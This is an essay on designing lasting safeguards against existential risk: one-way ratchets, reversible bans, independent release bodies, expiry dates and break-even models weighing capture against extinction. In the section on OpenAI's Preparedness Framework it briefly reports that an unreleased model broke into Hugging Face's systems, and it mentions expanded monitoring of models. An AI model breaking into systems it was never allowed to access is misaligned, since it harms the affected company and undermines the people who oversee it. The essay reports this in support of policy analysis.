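Any claim that a safeguard is nearly perfect has to rest on an argument about how it works, and the chance that the argument is wrong can easily be larger than the failure rate it implies. Suppose somebody is 90% sure of an argument that puts the risk of failure at 0.01% per century, and thinks the risk is 40%, like that of the oldest constitutions, if the argument is wrong. They should estimate the risk for the first century at about 4%, which is about 400 times the figure from the argument alone.

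The estimated risk of failure falls the longer a safeguard survives, because one with a 40% failure rate would probably not have lasted so long. After five centuries without a failure, the estimated risk for the sixth should be about 0.35%. Most of the doubt would therefore concern the first few centuries, when people would most need some way to change or abolish the safeguard.

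## One-way ratchets: rules that can be tightened but not loosened

Some safeguards let reviewers make a rule stricter but never looser, a compromise between a rule that people can change freely and one that nobody can change. For example, reviewers could extend a ban on engineering deadly viruses to cover newly discovered viruses, but no frightened or bribed government could narrow it.

### What a ratchet does

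A rule is a one-way ratchet if reviewers can remove activities from the set it permits but can never add any, including those they removed earlier. If the rule is a maximum, such as the amount of a pollutant a factory may discharge, it can only stay the same or fall.

When reviewers can tighten a rule but not loosen it, a single set of reviewers can ban an activity permanently. After 100 reviews, people may still do it only if all 100 sets of reviewers left it alone. A ratchet need not be strict, since one that starts out lax stays lax until somebody tightens it.

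### Why anyone would want one

Reviewers can mistakenly lift a ban on a deadly activity or keep a ban on a safe and useful one. If the activity could end civilisation, the first mistake cannot be undone, while the second deprives people of the activity's benefits.

Suppose a banned activity has a probability p of being fatal and, if it is safe, would make the future better by a fraction c. With the ban, the future is worth V. Without it, the future is worth (1 − p)(1 + c)V on average, so lifting the ban is worthwhile only if c is greater than p/(1 − p). V cancels out, so this threshold is the same whether people expect ten more centuries or ten million. If reviewers are 99% sure that an activity is safe, they should still keep the ban unless the activity would improve the whole future by more than about 1%, which very few single activities would do.

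That is a good reason for reviewers to be cautious, but cautious reviewers could refuse to lift the ban. The case for a ratchet also depends on reviewers being unreliable. A ban has to survive every review, so a hundred reviews create a hundred chances for lobbying, a flawed study or an impatient government to get it lifted. A ratchet removes those chances, but it also removes every chance to correct a mistaken ban, even after people have learned much more.

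### The two mistakes over 100 reviews

Suppose, for illustration, that each review has a 2% chance of wrongly banning a given valuable activity. Under a ratchet, no later review can lift the ban, so the chance that the activity is still allowed after 100 reviews is 0.98^100, or about 13%. Half of all such activities would be banned after about 34 reviews.

Now suppose reviewers can also reverse a mistaken ban, with a 20% chance at each review. A mistaken ban then lasts five reviews on average. In the long run the activity is permitted 0.20/(0.20 + 0.02) of the time, or about 91%.

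But reviewers who can lift mistaken bans can also lift vital ones. If they have a 0.1% chance of lifting a given vital ban at each review, the chance that they lift it at least once in 100 reviews is 1 − 0.999^100, or 9.5%. This assumes reviewers with rather good judgement, who are 200 times as likely to lift a given mistaken ban as a given vital one.

Whether the ratchet or the reversible rule is worse depends on how much of what people value the ratchet covers. Averaged over the 100 reviews, people are allowed to do the valuable activity about 42% of the time under the ratchet and 91% under the reversible rule. If wrongly lifting the vital ban kills everyone, extinction cuts off about 5% of the period on average under the reversible rule. So over 100 reviews, the reversible rule is better only if the activities at risk of a mistaken ban make up more than about a tenth of everything people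 value. Over 1,000 reviews the threshold rises to about 41%, because an early extinction also loses all the later reviews.

By this measure, a ratchet looks well worth having for a few kinds of virus research but terrible for technology in general. The answer also depends heavily on the 2% rate of wrongful bans. If reviewers wrongly banned a given activity only 0.2% of the time, it would have an 82% chance of still being allowed after 100 reviews, and the ratchet would do little harm.

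### Capture by tightening

These calculations treat mistaken bans as honest errors. Somebody who has captured the reviewers can also ban things on purpose.

A ratchet protects well against people who gain by loosening a rule, but not against people who gain by tightening it. The first group includes a chemical company that wants to sell something dangerous, or a general who wants a forbidden weapon back. In the second group, a company that already meets an expensive standard may want it raised until its smaller rivals cannot afford to comply. A government that controls the virus inspectorate might declare the universities where its critics work too dangerous to run laboratories. It could also ban publishing information about the inspectorate's methods, on the plausible ground that terrorists might read it.

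Such moves are hard to oppose because they look like extra safety, and sometimes are. Under a ratchet they are also permanent. Suppose there is a 1% chance at each review that some faction controls the reviewers, and that it loses control by the next one. The chance of at least one such episode in 100 reviews is 63%. If each later review has a 20% chance of reversing the faction's bans, they last five reviews on average. With a ratchet, even honest successors cannot lift them.

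A ratchet changes who has a reason to capture a safeguard, as well as how likely capture is. Control of the safeguard becomes useless to people who want to allow the danger it prevents, but more useful to people who want to impose lasting restrictions on others.

### When too much caution becomes the catastrophe

A ban that can't be loosened could be disastrous if the banned activity turns out to be the defence against another threat. For example, engineering a deadly virus might be the only way to make a vaccine, or astronomers might find a large asteroid heading for Earth after moving asteroids had been banned to prevent misuse. The usual argument for a ratchet fails in such cases because it assumes that wrongly keeping a ban does only limited harm.

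To extend the earlier numbers to this case, suppose there is also a 0.2% chance at each review that a new danger appears which only the valuable activity could stop, and that everyone dies if the activity is banned at the time.

| | Chance of extinction in the first 100 reviews | In the second 100, for worlds that got that far |
|---|---|---|
| Ratchet | 11% | 17% |
| Reversible rule | 11% | 11% |

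Over the first hundred reviews, the ratchet's extra bans are as deadly as the reversible rule's chance of lifting the vital ban. After that the ratchet is worse, because by then it has probably banned the defence and can only add more bans. With these numbers, the ratchet is the more dangerous rule in the long run if the chance of such a danger appearing is more than about 0.11% per review.

Nobody knows the real rate, and it must vary greatly between activities. It seems very low for a ban on one kind of weapon that is useless for defence. For computer hacking it may be high, because defenders need much the same skills as attackers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) predicts that AI models will soon do most security work, including defending against other models. If that is right, a country that had irreversibly banned AI with strong hacking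 skills would leave its hospitals and power grids exposed to such AI from elsewhere.

### Pledges under the Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement on climate change probably has the most famous ratchet. Each country submits a pledge every five years, and under Article 4 each new pledge "will represent a progression" beyond the one before. A country may also change its pledge between rounds, with a view to making it more ambitious.

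The Paris Agreement's ratchet applies only to what countries promise. Each government writes its own pledge, so a country can start low and raise it very little. Under the agreement, each new pledge "will" go beyond the last, which treaty lawyers generally read as weaker than "shall", and the committee that oversees compliance cannot punish anyone. A country can raise its pledges while its emissions grow without breaking any binding limit on emissions.

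A government that wants to loosen its commitments under the Paris Agreement can leave on a year's notice. The United States left in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 and left again in January 2026. Similarly, Fujimori in Peru and Chávez in Venezuela replaced constitutions they could not amend.

A country can easily recover from making an overly strict pledge under the Paris Agreement, because it can miss the target. But the agreement does very little to stop countries from loosening their pledges, which a ratchet against a fatal danger would need to do.

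### Pollution permits under the Clean Water Act

The US Clean Water Act contains a one-way ratchet. A factory or sewage works that discharges into a river needs a permit, which lasts at most five years. Section 402(o), which Congress added in 1987, generally forbids regulators to renew, reissue or modify a permit with weaker limits than before.

The exceptions are more interesting than the ban. Regulators can relax a limit if:

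- the plant has changed substantially;
- new information has appeared that would have justified a weaker limit originally;
- they made a technical or legal mistake when they set certain kinds of limit;
- events outside the owner's control make a weaker limit necessary and there is no reasonable remedy;
- the owner installed the required equipment, ran it properly and still could not meet the limit.

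Most of these exceptions let regulators correct mistakes that a pure ratchet would preserve. Congress also excluded revised regulations, guidance and test methods from what counts as new information, so an agency can't use that exception by rewriting its own guidance. No exception allows a limit weaker than the national standards in force at the time, or one that would violate the river's quality standard.

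This looks like a good design, and it works in easy conditions. Each limit covers one plant and one pollutant, an excessive limit seldom does much harm beyond costing money, and Congress can repeal the whole section. Regulators also learn within a few years whether a plant can meet its limit. The designers of a safeguard against extinction might wait centuries for evidence that a ban was unnecessary, and might never get any.

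### A rule written to restrain tightening

One American nuclear rule makes requirements harder to tighten. *§ 50.109 Backfitting*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines a backfit as a change to a plant, its design or its procedures that results from a new or changed demand by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC may generally impose a backfit only if a documented analysis shows that it would substantially increase overall safety or security and that the increase justifies the costs. Staff consider nine factors where relevant, including whether the added complexity would itself affect safety. NRC guidance gives discipline and predictability as reasons for the formal review.

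The rule is far from a ratchet towards laxity, because its cost test has exceptions. The NRC must order any backfit that is necessary for "adequate protection" of the public, regardless of cost. The test also does not apply when a plant is breaking its licence, or when the NRC is redefining how much protection counts as adequate.

Much therefore depends on what counts as "adequate" protection. Regulators who want to tighten rules can avoid the cost test by raising that standard. The NRC has recently used the same standard to defend loosening a rule. A 2009 rule required applicants for new reactors to show that the core would stay cooled, or the containment intact, if a large airliner hit the building. Critics of a plan to let that rule expire said that adequate protection would be lost. The NRC replied that the rule had always been an enhancement and was never needed for adequate protection,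 according to Nuclear News' *NRC moves forward with sunset of aircraft impact assessment rule* (2026).

The wider trend is now towards looser rules. An executive order of May 2025 told the NRC to reconsider the assumption that cancer risk rises in proportion to radiation dose, however small the dose, and the law firm Pillsbury reports that the NRC proposed major changes to its radiation rules on 1 July 2026. The backfit rule did not cause this shift and would not have prevented it, because the rule protects existing plants from new demands and the pressure to loosen came from the president.

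The backfit rule's best idea is to put the burden of proof on one side instead of forbidding changes. For ordinary improvements, people who want to tighten a rule have to show that the change is justified. A safeguard against extinction could reverse this by requiring very strong evidence from anyone who wanted to loosen it.

### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

AI companies' safety policies are mostly voluntary, so a company that writes one can also weaken it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the safeguards the company must have for models that could help cause "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It is nearly the opposite of a ratchet, because it states in advance when OpenAI may lower its requirements.

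OpenAI can lower its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, then judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The argument for the clause is that one company's safeguards do less good when attackers can use a rival's model instead. Suppose safeguards would cut the yearly risk from OpenAI's model from 1% to 0.1%, but nine tenths of the attackers they stop would succeed with the rival's model. The safeguards would then lower the total risk by only 0.09 percentage points. They might also drive customers to the less careful rival.

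If every company had such a clause, each could lower its safeguards to slightly above those of the least careful company, which would in effect set the standard for the industry. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and included comments from Max Tegmark, president of the non-profit Future of Life Institute. OpenAI also judges for itself whether it has met the conditions. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them.

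The 2025 version also tightened and loosened other parts of the framework. It made AI self-improvement a tracked category of its own, dropped persuasion from the framework and moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of subjects for research. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) called the framework "a living document".

That version was still in use in September 2026. OpenAI (2026) wrote on 28 May that the framework remained the foundation of its approach, alongside a new document on legal requirements. In August the company said it would change the framework. One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and a forthcoming model called Astra looked as though it might reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewriting was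 under way. But OpenAI used the existing framework when it concluded on 1 September that Astra met the threshold, and its *Path to Astra* linked to the April 2025 announcement. So the clause about rivals was still there when the company designated its first Critical model, although OpenAI had predicted in the 2025 text that it would update the framework before any model got that far.

OpenAI tightened its safeguards that summer. It paused some training for two weeks, kept its largest planned run on hold and extended its monitoring, which it estimated would use computing power equal to roughly 20% of the amount being monitored. Nothing in the framework stops it from relaxing these measures later. A ratchet would, but it might also be captured. A company that already devotes that much computing power to monitoring has an honest reason to want the same required of its rivals, because their models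 could be dangerous, and a selfish one, because some of them could not spare the computing power. Outsiders would find it very hard to tell which reason was motivating the company.

On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. If governments made such limits a ratchet, they would have to be as careful about who could tighten them as about who could loosen them.

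### Release by several independent parties

A ratchet could let several separate bodies loosen a rule, but only if they all agree. The table uses the same numbers as before. Each body, acting alone, would lift a mistaken ban at 20% of reviews and a vital ban at 0.1%, and the bodies decide independently.

| Who can lift a ban | Chance that people may do the valuable activity after 100 reviews | Chance that somebody lifts the vital ban within 100 reviews |
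|---|---|---|
| Nobody (a ratchet) | 13% | 0 |
| One body | 91% | 9.5% |
| Two bodies, if both agree | 67% | 0.01% |
| Three bodies, if all agree | 33% | 1 in 10 million |

Having two bodies keeps most of the benefit of a reversible rule and removes nearly all of the danger. Adding a third brings little noticeable safety and halves the chance of keeping the useful activity.

The 0.01% is too low, though. If a tenth of wrong decisions come from something that affects all the bodies at once, such as the same faulty study or the same AI adviser, the chance for two bodies rises to about 1%, and the chance for three is barely lower. Honest bodies would also tend to agree about clear mistakes, because they would see the same evidence, so the 67% and 33% are probably too low as well. Both corrections make two bodies look better than three.

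The lock would protect against capture by tightening only if it applied to tightening as well as loosening. But if several bodies also had to agree before anyone could tighten the rule, they might be too slow in an emergency.

### Expiry dates

One way around this is to let a single body tighten the rule immediately, but only temporarily. The new restriction would lapse unless a different body confirmed it at the next review. If the second body wrongly confirmed a mistaken ban 20% of the time, the chance of a lasting mistake would fall from 2% to 0.4% per review, and the valuable activity would have about a 67% chance of still being allowed after 100 reviews. A captured reviewer could do harm for only one period. A vital ban would be at risk once, when it came up for confirmation, instead of at every review.

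Recurring expiry dates are much riskier. Suppose a vital ban lapses unless reviewers renew it, and they have a 1% chance of failing to do so at each review, perhaps because of a deadlock. Over 100 reviews, the ban would have a 63% chance of lapsing at least once, even if nobody argued for lifting it.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is now trying expiry dates on a small scale. To carry out an executive order, the NRC's *The Sunset Rule* (2025) set selected regulations to expire a year after the rule took effect, unless the NRC extends them after hearing public comments, which it can do as many times as it likes. Many of the selected regulations have little effect, such as hearing procedures that nobody has ever used. The NRC left out rules that it needs to meet its legal duty to protect the public, so most of the expiry dates apply where a mistake would do little harm. Future rules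 covered by the order will expire within five years unless extended, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Confirms Effective Date of Direct Final Rule Adding Conditional Sunset Dates*.

After objections, the NRC dropped the airliner rule from the list in January 2026 (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2026), then put it back in April. The rule will expire on 8 April 2027 unless the NRC extends it, by up to five years. In 2009 the NRC estimated the rule's costs in figures but not its benefits, and concluded that the benefits were larger. It now concludes that they are smaller. Its reasons include better airport security, a wave of small reactors that would each bear the cost, and newer regulations that cover some of the same ground. It may well be right, but a safeguard whose benefit nobody has measured is easy to retire on somebody's judgement, and the benefits of most safeguards against extinction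 would be at least as hard to measure.

### Limits on scope

A ratchet does less damage if it covers less. Bostrom suggests narrow measures against engineered diseases, such as background checks on staff in certain laboratories, and having a few closely monitored companies sell custom DNA so that fewer people need their own synthesis machines. A ratchet on who may own such a machine would not restrict most of biology. Bostrom considers these measures only partial protection against a limited set of dangers. If nuclear bombs were as easy to make as in his thought experiment, governments might ban glass and confiscate batteries, and people would live without electricity. Even a ratchet that strict might be worth having in that world, but it would be a disaster if the danger turned out to be a false alarm.

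A limit on a ratchet's scope holds only if reviewers can't widen it by interpretation. If the ratchet covers "dangerous pathogens" and the inspectorate decides what is dangerous, a captured inspectorate can extend it to almost any microbe without changing the text. A closed list of named organisms and techniques would be harder to extend this way, but it would be out of date as soon as somebody developed a new organism or technique, so reviewers would need a way to add entries. If additions were temporary until a second body confirmed them, reviewers could respond quickly to a real discovery, and the second body could question additions that seemed aimed at a critic's laboratory.

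## Weighing the safeguard against the extinction risk it prevents

The earlier inequality counted all bad endings as equally bad. A fairer comparison gives each ending its own value.

### The break-even condition

If a century in which people flourish is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, a future without the safeguard is worth its expected number of good centuries, U. With a baseline extinction risk of one in six per century, U is 6. (Thorstad gets 5 because he counts a century only if people survive it.) U should already allow for any risk of tyranny that exists without the safeguard.

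A world with the safeguard gets this century, worth 1. Then one of four things happens:

- somebody captures the safeguard, with probability c, and the rest of the future is worth C;
- the safeguard fails brittly, with probability b, and the rest is worth B;
- the catastrophe happens anyway, with probability r, and the rest is worth 0;
- none of these happens, and the world faces the same prospects as before.

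If the whole future with the safeguard is worth W, then

W = 1 + cC + bB + (1 − r − c − b)W

which rearranges to

W = (1 + cC + bB) / (r + c + b)

The safeguard is worth having if W is greater than U, so the condition is

1 + cC + bB > (r + c + b) × U

If C and B are both 0, this is the earlier inequality again.

This example reuses the earlier invented numbers, with a residual risk of 0.1%, a capture risk of 1%, a brittle-failure risk of 0.5% and a baseline of one in six. If brittle failure only returns people to the baseline, B equals U, so bB on the left cancels b × U on the right. The condition becomes 1 + 0.01C > 0.011 × 6, which holds as long as C is above about −93. The safeguard is therefore worth having unless capture is worse than losing about 93 centuries of flourishing, or about 90 if brittle failure always means extinction.

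The limit depends much more on the capture risk. The table shows the lowest value, measured in good centuries, that a captured future can have for the safeguard to be worth having. It keeps the residual risk at 0.1% and assumes that brittle failure returns people to the baseline.

| Capture risk per century | Baseline of one in six | Baseline of 5% | Baseline of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −988 | −960 | −800 |
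| 1% | −93 | −78 | 10 |
| 5% | −14 | about 0 | 82 |
| 10% | −4 | 10 | 91 |

If U is positive, the safeguard is worth having only if life after capture would still be fairly good. With a baseline extinction risk of 1% and a capture risk of 1%, the captured future would have to be worth at least ten good centuries. If the capture risk is instead Caplan's 2.8% per century for a unified world, and the baseline is one in six, U is about −30. The risk from undiscovered asteroids is about one in 50,000 per century, which makes U so large that even a tiny chance of misuse outweighs the benefit.

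If the risk of capture is 1% per century, people get about a hundred good centuries on average before somebody captures the safeguard. If capture is worse than losing a hundred good centuries, the safeguard does more harm than good, even when the alternative is immediate extinction.

### How bad a captured future might be

Whether capture is worse than losing 93 centuries depends mostly on how long it lasts. Caplan's estimate covers regimes that last at least a thousand years. A thousand-year tyranny would be as bad as losing 93 good centuries only if each of its centuries were more than nine times as bad as a good century is good. But Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think an institution run by AGI could last for millions of years. Over one million years, each century would need to be only about a hundredth as bad as a good one is good.

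*Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes permanent totalitarian rule as a fate as bad as extinction or worse, because it would leave billions of people in a terrible situation with very little hope of recovery.

*Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) gives a reason to think that there is no limit to how bad a future can be. In its example, all the resources of the solar system support a huge number of beings in excruciating pain. Making this future ten times bigger seems to make it about ten times worse, even though making a wonderful society ten times bigger may not make it anything like ten times better. If that is right, a captured future could have a value far below −93.

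Most people who captured a safeguard would have no reason to torture anyone, though. MacAskill points out in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that a dictator with advanced AI might rule mainly over digital people, and could design them to approve of the regime. Such a future might contain a lot of happiness. People who care only about how lives feel might give it a positive value, while people who care about freedom might give it a negative one, so the two groups could agree on the probabilities and still disagree about the safeguard.

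The value of preventing extinction is also debatable. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation if humans died out and most other mammals survived. He puts the chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe if no civilisation from Earth did at around 50%. If those civilisations were as good as a human one, preventing human extinction would be worth about 75% less than it seems, because there is only about a one in four chance that extinction would leave this region empty for good.

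If extinction has some value, that value is added to every other term in the calculation, so the limit becomes 93 centuries worse than extinction, whatever value extinction has. A tyranny that lasted millions of years would also deny any successor species its chance.

### Huemer's case for watching everyone

Michael Huemer is a philosopher at the University of Colorado and an anarchist. In July 2026 he was still explaining on his blog, Fake Noûs, how a society could have law and defence without a state. But in his 2020 post *The Case for Tyranny*, he sets out an argument for a very intrusive state that he finds hard to answer.

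Huemer calculates that if humanity lasts another million years, with eight billion people alive at any time and each living 80 years, about 100 trillion people are still to come. A decision that adds a one-in-a-million chance of extinction therefore loses 100 million lives on average, although most people would dismiss a risk that small.

He then extrapolates from the history of technology. Advances generally let people do bigger things for less money and effort, and nearly anything that can do great good can also do great harm. If this continues, one person will eventually be able to destroy everything cheaply. Huemer expects extinction almost immediately after that, because among eight billion people somebody is bound to think destroying everything is a good idea. Education and moral progress would make such people rarer, but he doubts they could make them rare enough.

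Huemer considers three remedies. Governments could restrict only the dangerous technologies, as they do with nuclear weapons, but they might not foresee every danger. They could build defences, but these also depend on foreseeing the danger, and destroying things is usually cheaper than protecting them. His example is the Cold War, when the US defence secretary Robert McNamara told the Soviets that America would answer a missile shield by building more missiles. The remaining option is to watch everyone at all times, especially government officials. Huemer ends by asking readers for a better idea.

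Huemer's fear corresponds to a baseline risk near 100% per century, which makes U about 1 in the break-even condition. This lowers the limit on capture only from −93 to −99, so even someone who accepts his whole argument about technology should reject the safeguard if capture would be bad enough.

His argument also makes a residual risk of 0.1% look optimistic. Suppose that one person in a million would destroy the world if they could, as in Bostrom's illustration, and that each of these 8,000 people tries once in a century. To keep the residual risk at 0.1%, the system could miss only about one attempt in eight million. If it missed one in 10,000, the chance of extinction that century would be about 55%.

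Huemer's extrapolation may fail, since nobody knows whether a cheap way to kill everyone is physically possible. He also rejects defences rather quickly. A vaccine can be cheaper than the disease it prevents, and detection can improve as fast as weapons do. But he needs only one technology that nobody can defend against in time, and it is hard to be confident that there isn't one.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković offers something like the better idea that Huemer asked for. He wants researchers to map which technologies lead to which others, so that governments could spot dangerous technologies before anyone developed them. Targeted restrictions might then work after all. He admits that the map would be enormously complex. It would also help people who want to cause destruction find those technologies, just as a complete catalogue of asteroids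 would help an attacker.

Ćirković also thinks that totalitarian rule radicalises a significant fraction of the people who want to destroy civilisation, which would count directly against mass surveillance. The effect is named after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If repression doubled the number of would-be destroyers from 8,000 to 16,000, the surveillance system would have to halve the share of attempts it misses just to keep the risk where it was. A novel is weak evidence for the size of the effect, but the direction seems plausible.

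### Tabarrok's case against an empowered world government

The writer Maxwell Tabarrok argues that a world government strong enough to do what Bostrom describes would raise existential risk overall. He leaves aside the misery such a government would cause and considers only whether it would keep humanity alive.

To prevent extinction permanently, a government would have to stay in power indefinitely. Tabarrok expects at least 15% of the population to resent and resist constant surveillance, and thinks the government would respond with executions and scapegoats. The deaths of that many people would meet Bostrom's threshold for devastation, so suppressing dissent could come close to the disaster the government was meant to prevent. The government would also have a reason to block harmless inventions, because new industries create new rivals. Blocking them would leave people without defences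 against the next danger.

Tabarrok also thinks that the government would want dangerous technology for itself. It would need AI to watch everybody, and Bostrom suggests that it might keep nuclear weapons to deter rebels. A government trying to stay ahead of its own subjects would look for the inventions it was supposed to prevent.

Finally, a government with the power to solve a problem may have no reason to solve it. Most countries could tax pollution within their own borders, yet many subsidise fossil fuels and wasteful farming because well-organised groups benefit. Tabarrok expects a world government to be worse, because it could spread the cost of each favour over billions of people and each voter would have even less reason to pay attention.

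These are good reasons to think that the residual risk would be well above 0.1% and that the capture risk might be above 1%, but they don't show that the total risk would rise. If every failure counts as a total loss, the safeguard increases the danger only if its three risks add up to more than the baseline. With Ord's baseline of one in six, they would have to be about ten times as large as in the invented example. With a baseline of 1%, Tabarrok would very probably be right.

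Jebari and Adler reach the opposite conclusion because they think rivalry between great powers causes much of the danger. The Soviet Union built a programme able to produce up to 90 tons of weaponised smallpox, and accidentally released anthrax in 1979. A world without rival powers would have had much less reason to run such a programme. They also point to the $2.4 trillion that governments spent on their armed forces in 2023, some of which could go towards reducing other risks.

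The two sides disagree partly because they have different kinds of government in mind. Jebari and Adler would settle for a loose union of states, which would have little need to arm itself against its own citizens. Tabarrok writes about a state that watches everyone all the time. A loose union would probably be less likely to be captured, but it would also be worse at catching the lone destroyer whom Huemer fears.

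Tabarrok's own remedy is faster progress. If every dangerous invention has an antidote, people are safer when they discover many things at once, because the antidote is more likely to arrive in time. But a defence has to be deployed as well as discovered. A vaccine has to reach most of the world to protect people from an engineered virus that somebody has to release only once.

The record of past inventions also doesn't settle how dangerous new ones are, as one of Tabarrok's calculations illustrates. If people have made a billion inventions, and each batch of 100,000 carried a 0.007% risk of destroying civilisation, they had about a 50% chance of surviving them all. Tabarrok reckons that, if the number of inventions keeps growing as it has, people might make three billion a year by 2200. At the same risk per batch, they would then have only a 12% chance of surviving a year. He isn't predicting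 this. The real risk could be far lower, and history can't rule out either possibility.

### Why survival is not all that matters

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi object to judging a safeguard only by whether it prevents extinction or some other existential catastrophe. They argue against Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb that people who want to do the most good impartially should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe.

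In their main example, terrorists have acquired biological weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would cut this century's risk of extinction from 1% to 0%, but it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making the future 5% less valuable at every later time. Maxipok recommends the government. But if the future is worth 100 when humanity survives without the government, its expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it.

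They split the effect of any action into two parts:

change in expected value = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, K is the value of the future if people avoid it, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mean without and with the action. In the example, the first part is 0.01 × 100, a gain of 1, and the second is 1 × (95 − 100), a loss of 5. Anyone who considers only survival misses this loss.

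The break-even condition can account for this kind of loss. If life under a safeguard is only q times as good as a free century, q replaces the 1. With a baseline of one in six, a 1% capture risk and a captured future worth nothing, the safeguard is worth adopting as long as q is above 0.07, so life under it could be more than nine tenths worse. If the captured future is worth −50, q has to be above 0.57. When the baseline is very high, a safeguard can be worth large sacrifices of liberty, so it matters a great deal whether people have estimated the baseline honestly.

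The world government in the example comes out badly partly because it removes only one century's risk. Suppose instead that the 1% risk would return every century and the government would cut it to 0.1% for good. Even after the 5% loss, the future would then be worth 950 centuries with the government, compared with 100 without it. But if the government also had a 1% chance of capture per century, the future with it would be worth only 86 centuries, and people would be better off without it.

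Bostrom could reply that futures tend to be either very good or nearly worthless. On this view, a good enough civilisation might correct its faults over time and end up close to the best possible future, so a 5% loss would be temporary. MacAskill and Assadi doubt this. An immortal dictator might learn what is right and not care, or might avoid any argument that could change the regime's aims. Different groups might also control different parts of space, with some using their share well and others badly, so the total value could fall anywhere between the two extremes.

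Their argument seems right about irreversible losses. A temporary loss of diversity matters much less, so the 5% figure depends on the world government being hard to reform. An entrenched safeguard is also hard to reform, so people weighing one should count the harm it does while it works as well as the harm that follows if it fails.

### Why doing without a safeguard is not a safe default

Worlds without a safeguard may face more than extinction, the main risk considered so far. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in their Forethought paper that if society has a fixed chance each year of entering a state it will never leave, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. A 0.01% chance each year adds up to 63% over 10,000 years. If the chance ever falls permanently to almost nothing, they argue, something has probably already made society more stable.

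Keeping the future open may itself require a permanent rule against entrenching a dictatorship, which is a problem for anyone who opposes permanent safeguards in order to keep it open.

Many people would have reasons to make some arrangement last. Some dictators have wanted lasting influence, but a group of libertarians might also want permanent protection against interference. AGI adds a more ordinary reason. If it speeds up technology and politics enough, people could see several lifetimes' worth of wars and upheavals in a few years, and leaders might need a much more stable society just to live out their lives safely. Once they had achieved that stability, extending it might take little extra effort. Rival countries could also build AI systems to enforce compromises that neither side trusts the other to keep.

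MacAskill and Assadi think that a lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. MacAskill expects uncertainty about how good the future will be, measured as variance, to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. These judgements rest on very little data.

Competition can produce a future that almost nobody would have chosen. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls this an "evolutionary future". His historical example is farming, which fed more people from the same land. Farmers therefore gradually displaced hunter-gatherers, although early farmers were more malnourished and diseased. In the future, digital minds might compete for work by copying and modifying themselves, and gradually lose whatever does not help them compete.

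Assadi thinks that three things could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban harmful forms of competition, countries could coordinate very closely without one, or defence could become so much easier than attack that communities could safely ignore their rivals. Someone who puts the chance of each at 60%, given that the others have not happened, should put the chance that all three fail at 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6%. Assadi treats this as a minimum for the chance of an evolutionary future, leaving aside extinction and AI takeover. He leaves open how bad such a future would be. He warns that a world government would raise the risk of global tyranny, and suggests that coordination between countries may be more promising.

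A small risk of drifting into a bad order can make a safeguard worth having when it otherwise would not be. Suppose the baseline extinction risk is 1% per century, the safeguard has the usual numbers, and a lasting bad order is worth −50 centuries whether it comes from capture or from drift. If there is no drift, the future is worth 100 centuries without the safeguard and about 63 with it. If the world without the safeguard also has a 1% chance per century of drifting into a bad order, its future is worth 25 centuries, and the safeguard raises that to 39. The safeguard becomes the better choice once the chance of drift is above about 0.6% per century.

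A safeguard that prevents extinction also leaves more time for tyranny to arise. If the risk per century is one in six for extinction and 1% for tyranny, only about 6% of worlds without a safeguard end in tyranny, because nearly all the others go extinct first. If a safeguard cut the extinction risk to 0.1% per century and left the risk of tyranny at 1%, about 91% of worlds would end in tyranny. For someone who thinks tyranny is far worse than extinction, reducing the extinction risk alone could make things worse.

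### A danger that comes only once

The calculation also assumes that the danger returns every century. Bostrom distinguishes state risks, which last as long as people stay in some condition, from step risks, which come from moving to a new one. Asteroids are a state risk, because the total chance of an impact grows with every year people spend on Earth. The arrival of AI more capable than people may be largely a step risk. It might kill everyone, but if it turns out well, that particular danger may never come back.

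Suppose the whole one-in-six risk comes from a single transition this century, the risk afterwards is 0.1% per century, and every failure is worth nothing.

| Policy | Expected value in good centuries |
|---|---|
| No safeguard | 834 |
| Safeguard for one century, then abolished | 985 |
| Safeguard kept for ever | 63 |

As in the earlier example of a danger that goes away, keeping the safeguard for ever is by far the worst choice. A temporary safeguard is best unless there is more than about a 16% chance that people never manage to abolish it, in which case having no safeguard at all would be better.

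That chance may not be small, because a short period of entrenchment can grow into lock-in, as MacAskill warns. Surveillance introduced to get people safely through a dangerous transition would give leaders the means to entrench themselves. The people who had to give up the safeguard would also be best placed to extend it, and they could always say that the danger had not quite passed.

One precaution is a recurring expiry date, which MacAskill and Assadi suggest for major international laws. It suits a temporary safeguard better than a permanent one, since nobody loses much if a temporary safeguard lapses after the transition. But a date set too early could be fatal, and nobody can know exactly when a transition will end.

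It can also be hard to tell which kind of risk people face. The invention of nuclear weapons might have looked like a step risk in 1945, but the weapons are still dangerous 81 years later. Advanced AI could follow the same pattern if every new generation of systems brought a new chance of disaster. Someone who thinks a danger is equally likely to be a single step or a lasting state has good reason to prefer a safeguard that people can either renew or end.

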